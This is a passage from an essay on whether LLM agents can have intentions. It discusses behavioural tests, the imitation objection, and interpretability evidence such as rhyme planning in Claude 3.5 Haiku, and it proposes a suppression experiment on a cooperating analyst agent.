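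*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that when a language model runs inside a system that observes, reflects and plans, the result has a structure familiar from everyday psychology. If so, an analyst agent gives evidence of an intention when it looks for another way to get the readings, declines a task that would prevent the report and checks whether the writer has recovered. Any one of these acts could be imitation. The pattern is harder to explain as imitation if it also holds in new situations and each act stops when the report no longer has a point.

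Researchers can use the word "intention" in different senses, which can make it hard to see where they disagree. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) denies that cooperative behaviour in LLM agents reflects genuine intentions, but it also describes a program trained to recognise their "latent intentions" from records of games. These claims are consistent if "latent intentions" means only the strategies that best explain the agents' moves.

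For a test to settle whether an agent has a property, the formula of Cherep and colleagues requires that two agents with the same results do not differ in that property. If an intention requires consciousness or life, two agents could behave identically in every possible condition though only one had intentions, and no behavioural test could identify which. Behaviour in varied and unfamiliar conditions can weaken the sceptics' argument from imitation, because imitation explains it less well, but it has no bearing on the argument that an intention requires life. An evaluator should therefore say which sense of "intention" a conclusion uses. The functional sense is enough to predict whether an analyst will abandon its partner, but probably not to decide whether the analyst can be wronged.

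### Evidence from inside the model

A system's internal workings still matter on the functional view. If an intention is a state that guides planning, an agent with a separate stored response for every situation would lack one, however well it behaved. Researchers can look for such a state in a model's internal activity, but Freire and colleagues point out that a model may not use the information that researchers can read from it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal state and observing what happens. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found that it represented the board, and changed its behaviour by altering this representation.

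Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an example closer to intention. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity represented possible final words, such as "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had evidently chosen a target in advance and fitted the line to it, which is one of the things an intention does, but the example involves a single line of verse and no partner.

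With access to a model's weights, an evaluator could try something similar on the analyst. The evaluator would look for internal activity that is present when the analyst has agreed to produce the report with the writer and absent when it has only a separate job. The agreement would need to be worded in several ways, because the activity might otherwise represent only the word "together". The evaluator would then suppress that activity during the tests. If the analyst stopped calling the writer back, notifying it and preparing its handovers, but its tables remained as good as before, one state would seem to support all three kinds of behaviour. If only the friendly messages disappeared, the evaluator would probably have found a routine for politeness.
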